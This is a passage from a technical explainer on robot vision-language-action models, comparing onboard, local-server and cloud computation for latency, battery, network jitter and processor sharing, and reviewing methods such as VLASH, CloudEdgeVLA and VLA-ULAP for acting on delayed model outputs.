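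This experiment also shows that removing the network does not make a robot react immediately. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, each action chunk covered 1.6 seconds, and the model produced a new one only after the robot had finished the last. By the end of a chunk, the robot was acting on an image more than 1.6 seconds old, over three times the age calculated above for the first cloud system. The researchers chose this chunk length for the tests, so it is not a fixed limit of the model. A separate controller kept the G1 balanced and carried out the model's targets for the arms, hands and walking direction.

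### On-Device 2 and access to the models

On-Device 2 arrived with the rest of the second generation in July 2026. Its main improvement is adaptation to robots it has not controlled before. Parada reports that adapting it to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples and a few hours, even if the robot's shape and sensors are very different. This figure is not directly comparable with the 50 to 100 demonstrations quoted for the first On-Device, which were for teaching new tasks. Parada names three unfamiliar robots that the model learned to control, but gives no success rates for them. Neither her announcement nor the Google DeepMind product page compares On-Device 2 with the larger Gemini Robotics 2.

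Most developers can use only the planner. Since version 1.5, Google DeepMind has made the reasoning model available to developers and reserved the VLA for selected partners.

| Model | Role | Where it runs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Planner | Google's servers | Developers, through Google AI Studio |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | VLA | Not given in the announcement | Early-access partners |
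| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | VLA | Onboard | Trusted testers |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | VLA | Cloud | Partners, including Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics |

"Trusted testers" are developers Google has accepted into a restricted programme. In *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (June 2025), Google named Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools among those testing Gemini Robotics, and invited others to join a waiting list for the reasoning model. Google has not announced a price or a date for general access to version 2.5. Someone who buys a robot therefore cannot simply download and install On-Device 2.

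Those who are accepted do not get full control of the model either. Chen and colleagues could adapt On-Device only by submitting examples to a service that Google manages. The service returned a tuned model without revealing its weights, and it started again from the original model each time they added data. A robot can run On-Device without a connection, but tuning the model this way requires access to Google's service.

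### No planner in the offline package

On-Device 2 is only a VLA and does not include a long-horizon planner. Google DeepMind's product page lists images, text and actions as inputs, and only actions as output. Parada assigns the planning of multi-step jobs to ER 2, a separate model that developers access online. The first On-Device apparently lacked a planner too, since its model card recommends adding a reasoning model.

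Without the planner, a robot can still carry out tasks that take more than one movement. The first On-Device model could fold clothes and unzip bags, and Parada reported that it did better than other local models on complex instructions with several steps. But the package has no component that looks up the weather in London, chooses the clothes, or checks the suitcase before moving to the next item.

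The test of version 1.5 is the best available guide to how much performance is lost without the separate reasoning model. On long tasks, the VLA alone reached at most 44 percent progress, while the two models together often reached nearly 80 percent. On-Device 2 could do better than the 1.5 VLA because it is newer, or worse because it has to run on a robot's computer. It is also unclear whether On-Device 2 can write out intermediate steps before moving, as the 1.5 VLA did.

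A developer could use another vision-language model as the planner, running it on the robot or a local server to send On-Device 2 one instruction at a time. The text interface makes this possible, but the robot's computer would need room for both models if the planner ran onboard, and the failure rates with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that a general-purpose planner may give poor instructions. Without a planner, a person has to tell the robot to take the rain jacket from the wardrobe, check that it has done so, and then tell it to put the jacket in the suitcase.

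## What is gained and lost by moving computation off the robot

If a robot runs a planner and a VLA on its own computer, the two models have to share its memory, processor and battery. Running them on a server removes that load but makes the robot depend on a network. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects. The researchers work at the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft, which rents out cloud servers and so has an interest in the result. The study still covers the drawbacks of servers in as much detail as the benefits.

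### Five jobs on three robots

The researchers chose robots with very different prices and abilities. TurtleBot 4 is a $2,000 wheeled robot with a camera and no arm. Stretch 3 is a $25,000 wheeled robot with a gripper. For delicate handling, they used a pair of stationary SO-101 arms that cost about $300 each.

The onboard computers were Nvidia Jetsons: the Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory, the AGX Orin with 32 and the Thor with 128. The local servers were a DGX Spark workstation and a machine with an L4 GPU, and the cloud server had an A100 data-centre GPU. The robots sent their data over Wi-Fi 6 or a private 5G network. In the comparison below, the round trip to the A100 took less than 15 milliseconds, which is very fast for a cloud connection.

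| Job | Measure | AGX Orin | Thor | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map a lab from 30 seconds of video (TurtleBot 4) | Extra time compared with the A100 | 383% | 59% | – |
| Check whether the lab door is open (Stretch 3) | Time taken | 511 s | 360 s | 312 s |
| Turn a corner and avoid an unmapped obstacle (TurtleBot 4) | Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass tape from one arm to the other and box it (SO-101 arms) | Success rate | 30% | 80% | 80% |
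| Run DreamZero once (recorded video) | Time taken | Does not fit | 19.3 s | 6.2 s |

The Nano could run only the obstacle job, where it succeeded 70 percent of the time. On average, its map updates were about as fast as the other computers', but some took up to half a second, and the robot then detected the obstacle too late.

### Memory and speed on the robot

The obstacle job needed about 2 gigabytes of memory and DreamZero more than 120. The other models and the operating system together needed about 50 gigabytes, too much for the 32-gigabyte Orin. A robot could load each model only when needed, but every swap would take many seconds. The Thor had enough memory. According to Chiam and colleagues, the AGX Orin also comes with 64 gigabytes, which would be just enough for those models and the operating system, though the models would still have to share one processor.

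The 383 percent slowdown applies only to mapping on the Orin, which took nearly five times as long as on the A100. Most of that time was spent running a model that outlines each object in the image. Checking the door, which involves planning as well as perception, took 64 percent longer on the Orin and 15 percent longer on the Thor. Slow mapping matters most where people keep moving things, because the robot plans its route around objects that may no longer be there.

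The tape job shows how a delay can cause a failure. The arms ran π0.5, which took 60 milliseconds to produce an action chunk on the A100, 144 on the Thor and 440 on the Orin. Each chunk contained 50 movements, and the arms carried out 20 before switching to the next. In Physical Intelligence's own systems, 50 movements last one second. At that rate, 20 movements would last 400 milliseconds, so the Thor would produce the next chunk in time but the Orin would not. The researchers saw the arms stop and start with the Orin, and they failed when picking up the tape or passing it across, where an error of a few centimetres was enough to drop it.

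The A100 was more than twice as fast as the Thor on this job, but the arms succeeded equally often and took about 34 seconds with either. Extra speed may not help once the next chunk arrives in time. The Orin's result may depend partly on its software or settings. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports 310 milliseconds for π0.5 on an Orin and 127 on a Thor. At 310 milliseconds, the Orin would have met the 400-millisecond deadline.

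Software made a large difference in a broader test of onboard computers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, ran 18 open VLAs on a Thor, one of them with two ways of generating movements. They called a model fast enough if

T/H < 50 milliseconds

where T is the time for one run and H is the number of movements in the chunk. The limit comes from a simulated robot that makes 20 movements a second. Only 10 of the 19 configurations met it, with run times that ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds.

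A model's size explained at most 15 percent of this variation. VLA-0 has 3.8 billion parameters and GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion, yet VLA-0 took 53 times as long because it writes its movements as 208 pieces of text, one after another. Xu and colleagues made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster on the Thor by compiling it, using specialised software and storing its parameters at lower precision. A developer whose robot is too slow may therefore be able to fix this without a server. But the test is easier to pass for models with long chunks. A model that produces 50 movements per run can take almost 2.5 seconds and still pass, because the limit doesn't account for staleness.

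### How much battery a server saves

Pohland and colleagues estimated battery life for the Stretch 3 robot, whose sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. They compared computing on onboard Jetsons with sending data to a server from a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that would draw about 6 watts. The robot's 216 watt-hour battery would last six hours with the Pi. A high-end onboard computer would drain it up to 160 percent faster, in about 2.3 hours. They measured the computers' power use but did not run a robot until its battery was empty.

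The saving is this large partly because Stretch 3 uses so little power to move. In a humanoid, the saving depends on which onboard computer the server replaces. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia and Stanford, reports that the Figure 02 robot has a 2.25 kilowatt-hour battery that lasts about five hours, and that its two processors use up to half the power. The robot therefore draws an average of 450 watts, with up to 225 going to computing. If the processors draw the full 225 watts, replacing them with a 25-watt board for cameras and communication would extend battery life to about nine hours. If the same robot instead carried a Thor drawing 100 of its 450 watts, the replacement would extend battery life from five hours to only six.

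Making a model faster doesn't necessarily make the battery last longer. *LoopQ* (2026) found that lowering the precision of a model's parameters never reduced the energy a Thor used over a whole task. The Thor was also running the simulated environment, which may have hidden a small energy saving from the model.

### What the network takes back

To measure the effect of network delay, Pohland and colleagues repeated the tape job with π0.5 on the DGX Spark and added a delay that averaged 10 milliseconds each way, with a standard deviation of 15. The success rate fell from 80 to 70 percent. They describe this as a drop of over 10 percent, which is correct in relative terms (12.5 percent). If they again made 20 attempts under each condition, the difference is only two attempts and could be chance. The obstacle job gives some further evidence that delay lowers success, because its success rate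 fell from 100 to 80 percent under the same delay.

The arms became less accurate at the tape job even though they used real-time chunking, a method designed to make delays less harmful. Replacing the DGX Spark with the A100 brought the success rate back to 80 percent, because the A100 produced each chunk of actions fast enough to make up for the network delay.

An unpredictable delay is harder to handle than a steady one. The Next Web expresses this as a rule for deciding whether a control loop can use a given connection:

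L + kσ ≤ B

Here L is the expected delay, σ is its standard deviation, B is the time available, and k is a safety factor that depends on how often the reply may be late. In remote control, a steady delay of 100 milliseconds is workable, but one that varies between 30 and 200 milliseconds makes the robot's motion jerky.

A busy Wi-Fi network can produce such swings. Pohland and colleagues recorded the roughly 50 megabits a second that Stretch 3 sends to a server, then replayed the data from several devices at once on their Wi-Fi 6 network. The average round trip for another device sending almost nothing rose to nearly 25 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of up to 50. With k = 3, a designer would have to allow 175 milliseconds, seven times the average. These delays occurred even though the researchers had configured the network for low delay and kept neighbouring networks from interfering.

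The robot's camera images take up most of the network capacity. The tape job used three cameras and sent about 100 megabits a second without loss of detail, so ten such robots would need a gigabit a second. When the video was compressed to 12 and then 6.5 megabits a second, the arms succeeded less often. Reducing the data also made the maps less complete. At full quality, the map contained 59 recognisable objects. Lowering the resolution from 640×480 to 160×120 cut the data from 20.3 to 1.7 megabits a second but lost 19 percent of the objects. Reducing the frame rate from 15 frames a second to one lost 29 percent. The study's summary gives the loss from compression as nearly 20 percent for both handling and mapping.

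Chiam and colleagues point out that mobile chips have traditionally favoured downloads, while a robot mainly uploads. They recommend better cameras and image processing partly because images with random noise are harder to compress. A robot that moves between rooms also has to switch access points without a long interruption.

### A server down the hall

A local server can have a much more powerful processor than the robot, without the delay of a distant data centre. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Nvidia paper, calculates how long π0 would take to turn an image into movements, depending on where the model runs. All the servers in this table use a B100, a data-centre processor.

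| Where the model runs | Connection | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard, on a Thor | None | 53 ms |
| Local server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| Local server | 5G | 28 ms |
| Local server | 4G | 73 ms |
| Cloud, nearby data centre | Wired | 23 ms |
| Cloud, distant data centre | 4G | 273 ms |

By these figures, onboard computation is faster only when the connection is slow or the data centre is far away. But the calculation assumes ideal software and constant network delay. In a check on another processor, a well-optimised version of π0 reached 73 to 83 percent of the predicted speed. Jitter on a busy Wi-Fi network could also add far more than the 8 milliseconds in the table.

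Local servers had a similar advantage in a test that used real models and a simulated network. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems used four VLAs to compare a Thor with servers that a robot would reach over Wi-Fi 7. They found that a server could cut the delay to as little as a third of the Thor's. They limited the Thor to 70 of its possible 130 watts, so a robot with power to spare might narrow the gap.

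The same team tested its system with a fast cloud connection, which added 10 milliseconds each way. With 24 robots for each model, 18 to 24 percent fewer replies arrived on time than with a local server. The deadline was the time the Thor would have taken, between 50 and 156 milliseconds depending on the model. The added delay uses up a large part of a 50-millisecond deadline, leaving less time for robots to wait their turn.

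Distance matters much less for a large planner because the model takes so long to respond. In *LocalNav* (2026), a navigation system sent 475 queries to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and waited an average of 10.86 seconds for each answer, so cutting the network delay by 100 milliseconds would have shortened the wait by about 1 percent. A smaller model on an onboard AGX Orin could write an answer of about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) in roughly 10 seconds. For planners that give short answers, the cloud may therefore improve the plan without delivering it any sooner.

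*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* predicts that running the large part of a single VLA on a server and the small, movement-generating part on the robot would usually be slower than running the whole model onboard. In π0, the small part needs the large part's intermediate results, which amount to roughly 15 megabytes for each run and would take 44 milliseconds to send over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. This objection doesn't apply to split systems that send far less data. A latent vector of 4,000 two-byte numbers takes up 8 kilobytes, and an instruction such as "pick up the white cup" takes up less than 30 bytes.

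### One processor for several robots

An onboard computer can serve only one robot and has little to do while the robot carries out a chunk. A server can use that time for other robots, and it can also process several requests together. A VLA such as π0.5 spends much of each run reading parameters from memory, and a server can read them once for several robots. On the A100, Pohland and colleagues processed four π0.5 requests together in 158 milliseconds, compared with 253 milliseconds one after another. Before any network delay, each of the four robots would wait only about 10 percent longer than if it had its own Thor.

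Adamopoulos and colleagues served an average of 20 robots with one RTX 6000 Pro processor. At least 98 percent of the replies arrived within the time a Thor would have taken. At the paper's prices of about $5,500 for a Thor and $16,000 for the RTX 6000 Pro, 20 Thors would cost nearly seven times as much as the shared processor, which would be cheaper from the third robot onwards. These prices exclude the rest of the server, the network and the small computer each robot still needs. The robots were simulated, and each requested only two chunks a second.

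DreamZero is much more demanding. Chiam and colleagues, at the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, found that one B300, a newer data-centre processor, could run it for seven simulated robots. Each reply covers 1.6 seconds of motion, so a robot would stall if the next reply took longer than that to arrive. With seven robots, 99 percent of replies came within 1.16 seconds and none was late. The processor handled the robots one at a time because a single DreamZero request already keeps its arithmetic units busy. It could therefore spend at most 0.23 seconds on each robot every 1.6 seconds.

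In this test, Chiam and colleagues assumed the 10-millisecond round trip of a local server. They also had DreamZero refine its prediction in one step instead of several, without the usual retraining, and did not check whether robots could still do their tasks. The test therefore shows only how many robots the processor can supply with movements when the server is local.

Chiam and colleagues also compared the materials needed to make the chips. They estimate that, compared with onboard chips, a shared processor saves advanced silicon per robot once it serves more than about seven robots, and saves memory once it serves more than about five robots. Sharing a processor among seven robots running DreamZero would save some memory but hardly any advanced silicon. A VLA that lets 20 robots share a processor would save much more of both.

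Some gains from sharing processors depend on what sharing is compared with. *ROSA* reports up to 12 times the productivity of systems that give each robot, or each model on each robot, its own processor. The test used eight data-centre processors and up to 64 virtual robots. With one processor per robot, 56 of the 64 would have had none, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Compared with other systems that shared processors, productivity was at most 2.44 times as high. Productivity here counts movements delivered on time, weighted by the importance of the task, rather than finished products.

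Sharing can also make one robot wait for another's less urgent work. When Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 and the mapping job on the same A100, π0.5 took 75 percent longer under the default schedule and 230 percent longer under another. Reserving 90 percent of the processor for π0.5 reduced the slowdown to 3 percent, but each mapping step then took 261 percent longer. A factory could accept this because map updates can be delayed, but two robots about to grasp something both need their replies at the same time.

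### Why companies choose differently

Sunday Robotics, which makes a home robot called Memo, moved the robot's policy onboard in July 2026 after finding that Wi-Fi jitter was a dominant cause of failure. As a robot improves, network problems make up a larger share of its remaining failures. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that Memo folded laundry successfully in 778 of 785 attempts in unfamiliar homes. The median successful fold took 2 minutes and 13 seconds. A robot that asked a server for a chunk every second would make about 133 requests in that time. If one reply in 10,000 came late enough to ruin the fold, 1.3 percent of folds would fail, more than the 0.9 percent that failed for any reason in Sunday's tests.

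Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 off the robot. One-second chunks of actions, like those its earlier models produced, let a robot keep moving when a reply is somewhat late. Nvidia's DreamZero is hardly practical to run on the robot. Chiam and colleagues report that it needs two GB200 data-centre processors to run about seven times a second, while Pohland and colleagues found that a single run took 19 seconds on a Thor onboard computer.

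Nvidia's researchers also prefer servers for factories that run smaller models. In *ROSA*, Jiang and colleagues argue that shared servers are faster, save battery power and leave fewer processors idle. They expect a well-built Wi-Fi 7 network to add less than 5 milliseconds, and would keep motor control and emergency stopping on the robot. Nvidia sells processors for both robots and data centres, but earns a higher margin on those for data centres, according to Chiam and colleagues. For factories that often lose their connection, Nvidia recommends running models on the robot or on a nearby system.

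A factory with dozens of robots can pay for a dedicated network, share processors among the robots, and put the server in the building to avoid the delay of reaching a distant data centre. A robot on a farm or building site may have only a weak mobile signal, and an onboard Thor is predicted to be faster than a server reached over 4G, even if the connection is never interrupted. Developers who want a model as large as DreamZero currently have to run it on a server or choose a smaller model.

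Onboard computation is usually the better choice in a home. There is normally only one robot, so the cost of a $16,000 processor can't be split among several, and the owner may not want video of the bedroom to leave the house. A cheaper local server would keep the images at home and could let the robot work without the maker's servers. In Pohland and colleagues' test, the DGX Spark did as well on the tape job as the A100 when the connection was good. But a mobile robot would still have to reach the local server over the household Wi-Fi, competing with the family's phones and televisions for bandwidth.

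## How a robot acts on delayed instructions

How much a server's delay matters depends on what moves in the meantime. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup to the sink when someone half a metre away walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second. With a 250-millisecond delay, which the first Gemini Robotics model had, the person covers about 38 centimetres before the robot acts on the image, leaving a gap of about 12 centimetres. With a one-second delay, the person could cover 1.5 metres and may already be standing where the robot is about to go. The instruction "take the cup to the sink" is still right after either delay, because the sink hasn't moved.

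A robot can take longer than one delay to react. If the person appears just after the camera captures an image, the robot has to wait for the reply to that image and then for the reply to the next image. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest reaction time as 2L for a robot that requests its next action chunk while it is still moving, where L is the time from image to reply. For a robot that finishes each chunk first, the longest reaction time is D + 2L, where D is the duration of the chunk. If L is 250 milliseconds and D is half a second, the first robot may take up to half a second to react and the second up to a full second. The person walks 0.75 metres in half a second and 1.5 metres in a full second.

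### Words, vectors and movements

A server can send the robot a verbal step, a latent vector or an action chunk.

| Message | How long it stays useful | What the robot can correct locally |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal step, such as "pick up the white cup" | Usually until the step is finished | The whole movement, if a VLA runs onboard |
| Latent vector | From a fraction of a second to several seconds, depending on training | Positions and obstacles, if the fast layer receives current images |
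| Action chunk | Often well under a second if anything in the scene is moving | The robot's own motion; other changes only with an extra local model |

A verbal step stays valid longest because it doesn't specify positions. It becomes wrong when the task changes, for example when someone else has picked up the cup, or when the robot has finished the step but the server hasn't detected this yet. But the robot needs its own VLA to turn the words into movement, whereas it can act on a latent vector with a much smaller network and on an action chunk with only a motor controller. A developer who wants less computing on the robot therefore usually has to accept messages that go out of date sooner.

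How long a latent vector stays useful depends on what it encodes. If it includes a cup's position, that part is wrong as soon as the cup moves, but if it encodes only which cup to grasp, it can last as long as a sentence giving the same instruction. A fixed training offset like Helix's would not suit a server's variable delay.

### Correcting an action chunk

While a robot waits for a new chunk, its own motion is the easiest change to correct for, because it already has the commands it will carry out. VLASH, the method that Tang and colleagues developed, adds those commands to the robot's current position:

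ŝ_{t+Δ} = s_t + a_t + … + a_{t+Δ−1}

Here s_t is the current position, each a is an upcoming movement, and Δ is the delay in steps. If the hand is 30 centimetres from the robot's base, and the next two movements will take it 2 and 3 centimetres further, VLASH has the model generate a chunk that starts at 35 centimetres. Existing VLAs made little use of position readings, so Tang and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples that paired one image with several later positions. The correct movement differed for each position, so the model couldn't predict it from the image alone.

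VLASH works well for short delays. Tang and colleagues tested it with the model π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The simulated robot succeeded 94.6 percent of the time with a delay of three steps, compared with 96.8 percent without delay. A real robot using VLASH returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves, but returned none when the same model was run in three other ways. The model ran on a laptop, so its images were only slightly out of date.

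VLASH updates the robot's position but not the image, so it can't correct for a cup or a person that has moved. *EagleVLA* (2026) raises this objection and adds that the method becomes less effective as the delay grows. *AsyncShield* (2026) describes a similar correction for robots that navigate with a VLA in the cloud. The robot adjusts an old command for the distance it has since travelled, and uses a laser distance sensor to avoid obstacles. The sensor can detect an approaching person even if the image the server used did not show them.

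*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared several ways to correct for delay, using SmolVLA, a small VLA, on LIBERO. Without correction, the success rate fell from about 61 percent with no delay to 10–12 percent with a delay of 20 steps. Real-time chunking fits each new chunk of movements to those the robot will make before that chunk arrives. This prevents a jerk between chunks, but the new chunk is still based on an old image. The original version's success rate fell from about 75 to 20 percent. A2C2 adds a small network that adjusts every movement using the newest image, and its success rate fell only from about 70 to 58 percent.

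VLASH kept 55–56 percent in the same test when Agouzoul trained it for delays of up to 8 or 16 steps. But the simulation gave it the arm's true future position, which a real robot would have to estimate, so these figures are an upper bound. In a separate set of simulated physics tasks, training for long delays lowered VLASH's success by nearly 10 percentage points when the delay was short.

### How CloudEdgeVLA separates goals from positions

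In CloudEdgeVLA, the system that Peng and colleagues described in August 2026, the server sends features instead of finished movements. Written out in full, the formula for the robot's movement is:

h_{t−k} = f(o_{t−k}, ℓ)

â_t = g(h_{t−k}, v(o_t))

The 7-billion-parameter model f runs on the server and turns an image k steps old and the instruction ℓ into the features h. The small vision network v runs on the robot and processes the current image. The action head g, also on the robot, uses both results to predict the next eight movements. The features consist of 56 vectors, one for each of the seven dimensions of each movement. The robot uses the newest features it has received and never waits for the server. The action head gets no information about the features' age.

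For each moment in a recorded demonstration, Peng and colleagues gave the large model two images, the current one and one from 1 to 20 steps earlier. The action head combined each result with the same current image. They then compared both predictions with a_t, the movement in the demonstration at the current moment:

Loss = (1 − λ)‖â_fresh − a_t‖₁ + λ‖â_stale − a_t‖₁

Each term sums the absolute errors in one prediction. The weight λ starts at zero and rises during training, so the model learns the task before it has to tolerate delay.

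If the older image shows an open hand 20 centimetres from a cup and the current one shows the fingers around it, the right movement now is to close the fingers. If the old features make the arm keep reaching, the second error is large. Because the age of the older image varies at random, the hand's position in it is a poor guide to the right movement, but the goal of grasping that cup is still a good guide. Training therefore favours server features that encode the goal, and the robot gets positions from its own camera. Peng and colleagues point out that the loss encourages this division but doesn't guarantee it.

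The system was tested on LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks, with each delay drawn at random between one step and a maximum. The table gives the average success rate over the four groups.

| System | No delay | Up to 10 steps | Up to 20 steps | Up to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudEdgeVLA | 96.0% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 73.5% |
| VLASH | 96.8% | 56.3% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, the model CloudEdgeVLA builds on | 96.9% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 0% |

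With delays of up to 40 steps, or two seconds at 20 steps a second, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded 63.8 to 78.0 percent of the time, depending on the task group, while VLASH reached at most 6.4 percent. The longest delay in CloudEdgeVLA's training was 20 steps, so the model had learned to handle delays longer than those it trained on.

VLASH's near-total failure in the table may be partly due to how Peng and colleagues set it up. Tang and colleagues tested VLASH on LIBERO only with delays of up to three steps. In Agouzoul's test, even a version trained on delays of at most four steps succeeded about 49 percent of the time with a delay of 20 steps, although it used a different VLA and was given the arm's true future position. OpenVLA-OFT, which failed almost completely at 20 steps, is a better baseline because CloudEdgeVLA uses the same large model.

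LIBERO's scenes also change slowly, and little moves apart from the arm and whatever it is holding, which makes delay easier to handle. The results mainly show that the system can tolerate an old view of its own arm. They are much weaker evidence that it could cope with something that moves independently, such as a person walking through the kitchen.

Peng and colleagues tested their design with parts removed, on one task group with delays of up to 10 steps. The full system succeeded 94.2 percent of the time. Success fell to 80.6 percent without the current image and to 84.6 percent without training on delayed images. OpenVLA-OFT, which had neither, succeeded 3.6 percent of the time under the same delays, so either change alone recovered most of the loss. A much larger vision network on the robot raised success by only 0.6 points, so the local part can stay small.

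The training slightly reduced accuracy when there was no delay. On 80 moments from recorded demonstrations, CloudEdgeVLA's average error with a current image was 0.023 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.020 for OpenVLA-OFT. With an image 20 steps old, CloudEdgeVLA's error was 0.048 and OpenVLA-OFT's was 0.421.

In a small test, a real Franka arm had to put a toy bear in a box. In half of the trials, the researchers moved the target by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was reaching. They also added an artificial delay on top of the system's normal delay.

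| Added round-trip time | CloudEdgeVLA, target still | CloudEdgeVLA, target moved | VLASH, target still | VLASH, target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 ms | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1,000 ms | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With ten trials per condition, the difference between nine successes and six could be due to chance, but the difference at one second is too large for that. The moving target was an easy case compared with a walking person, who covers 10 centimetres in about 70 milliseconds. The robot side of the system ran on a desktop workstation with an RTX 5080 processor, so the trials don't show how fast it would run on a battery-powered computer.

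### Delays among moving people

Navigation researchers have tested longer delays around people. *AsyncVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2026) runs a model of more than 8 billion parameters on a remote workstation and a 76-million-parameter network on a mobile robot. The small network receives the large model's features, the current image, and a combination of the current image and the older one that the large model used. By comparing the two images, the small network can infer how the robot and its surroundings have moved since the older one was taken.

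Most recorded driving is uneventful, so it gives a network few examples of reacting to changes. In training, Hirose and colleagues gave extra weight to moments when the right path had changed since the older image, for example because a pedestrian had stepped in front of the robot. In real-world tests with delays of up to six seconds, they report a success rate more than 40 percent higher than that of earlier methods. A person can walk nine metres in six seconds, so the robot has to use its own camera to avoid people, though the server's features can still help it decide where to go.

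CloudEdgeVLA's action head receives no information about how old its features are. In *TIC-VLA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the fast layer both the age of the slow layer's output and the distance and angle the robot had moved since. They trained it with delays of up to 10 seconds, then continued training it in simulated buildings and streets with people walking around. Here the delay comes from a slow model on the robot rather than from a network, but the fast layer must still act on old output. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same robot, but recording the time of each image takes very little effort, and Peng and colleagues themselves recommend it for long interruptions.

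A latent vector's age only partly predicts whether it is still useful. *AceVLN* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared old and fresh latent vectors in simulated navigation and found that most of the difference between them hardly affected the robot's next movement. The part of the difference that mattered most was typically about 6 percent as large as the rest, but changed the movement more than four times as much. It also grew unevenly, so a vector could stay useful for a while and then quickly become outdated.

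In AceVLN, a system by Zheng and colleagues, the robot tracks how far its view has drifted from the view the server used to compute the current vector, and requests a new vector when the drift passes a threshold. In one test with a round-trip time of about 172 milliseconds, a robot that called the server on a fixed schedule reached its goal 58.9 percent of the time, and one trained to tolerate delay, as in CloudEdgeVLA, reached it 62.0 percent of the time. AceVLN reached 63.8 percent with half as many server calls as the delay-trained version. These modest gains suggest that tolerating old information and replacing it at the right moment both help.

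When a reply is late, AceVLN can also estimate how the vector would have changed by extending its most recent change in the same direction. In one example, this brought the old vector 19 percent closer to the correct one before a turn but took it 6 percent further away afterwards, so the robot stops extrapolating when its view begins to change in a different direction. In tests that added a full second of delay for two seconds out of every 20, this method raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points.

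### Alternating between the server and a small local model

*VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, September 2026) avoids old features altogether. It gets some action chunks from a large VLA on a server and the rest from a very small model on the robot, which provides fresh answers in place of delayed ones from the server. The local model has about 7.4 million parameters, roughly 1/400 the size of GR00T N1.7, one of the server models tested.

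The local model takes the current camera images, the robot's position and its recent movements. The movements help because a hand approaching a cup can look much like a hand withdrawing from it. The model also receives a code for the task, but no internal data from the server's VLA. Developers can therefore add it to an existing VLA without changing that VLA, and train it in a few minutes on a few hundred successful attempts. In most of the tests below, the robot averaged the outputs of two such models.

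The robot uses a counter to choose which model supplies the next chunk. The counter starts at ρ, the share of chunks that should come from the robot, and the first chunk always comes from the server. Before each later chunk, the robot adds ρ to the counter. If the total is at least 1, the local model runs and the robot subtracts 1. Otherwise, the robot calls the server. With ρ = 0.75, the totals are 1.5, 1.25, 1.0 and 0.75, so the robot runs three local chunks after the first server chunk, then calls the server again and repeats the pattern.

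Cao and colleagues tested the system with four server models in simulation. The table shows selected settings from a wider range.

| Server model and test | Success, server model alone | Success with VLA-ULAP | Reduction in server calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 93.2% | 88.5% | 50.9% |
| VLA-JEPA, LIBERO | About 98.8% | 96.3% | 77.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, simulated kitchens | 65.8% | 64.8% | 49.2% |
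| X-VLA, five instructions in a row | 69.0% | 67.6% | 45.3% |

The system made 45.3 to 77.3 percent fewer server calls and kept 95.0 to 98.5 percent of the original success rate. The reduction for VLA-JEPA is large partly because its chunks contain only 7 movements, compared with 16 for GR00T. If the tasks took about as many movements as before, the robot called the server roughly once every 31 to 33 movements in both LIBERO tests.

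A developer could also reduce server calls by having the robot carry out more of each chunk, but the robot would then act on older images. When Cao and colleagues increased the number of movements between SmolVLA's server calls from 20 to 50, calls fell by 53.4 percent and success fell from 64.9 to 50.3 percent. When they used local chunks between server calls instead, calls fell by 56.9 percent and success was 65.0 percent. Both methods made about the same number of server calls, so the benefit came from using fresh images.

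Fresh images helped even more when obstacles moved. In two simulated tasks, Cao and colleagues delayed π0.5, which ran on the server, by three steps (150 milliseconds) and did not delay the local model. Replacing half of the scheduled server chunks with local ones raised the success rate from 77.5 to 88.5 percent at putting two coffee pots on a stove, and from 50.0 to 65.5 percent at putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The researchers had chosen these two tasks from five after testing how delay affected each, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on a typical task.

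Cao and colleagues also tried calling the server early when the current situation looked unlike those the local model was trained on. This reduced errors on recorded attempts by 1.4 to 2.1 percent but didn't consistently raise success when the robot was acting, so they kept the fixed schedule. Zheng and colleagues did find a benefit from flexible timing, but their trigger detects when the server's last message no longer fits the scene, rather than when the scene differs from the local model's training.

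In the real-world trials, Cao and colleagues had an SO-101 arm try to put a ping-pong ball in a bowl or a glue stick in a cup. Each system attempted each task 75 times. Three out of four chunks after the first came from the local models. At 30 movements a second, the arm worked for about 1.6 seconds at a time without new output from the server.

| Task | Successes, server model alone | Successes with VLA-ULAP | Server calls per success, alone | Server calls per success, VLA-ULAP |
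|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in bowl | 63 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| Glue stick in cup | 72 of 75 | 73 of 75 | 19.0 | 5.3 |

The higher success rate with the ball could be chance, but the trials show no sign that fewer calls did harm. A third of the attempts used starting positions absent from the training data, though the objects and tasks were the same.

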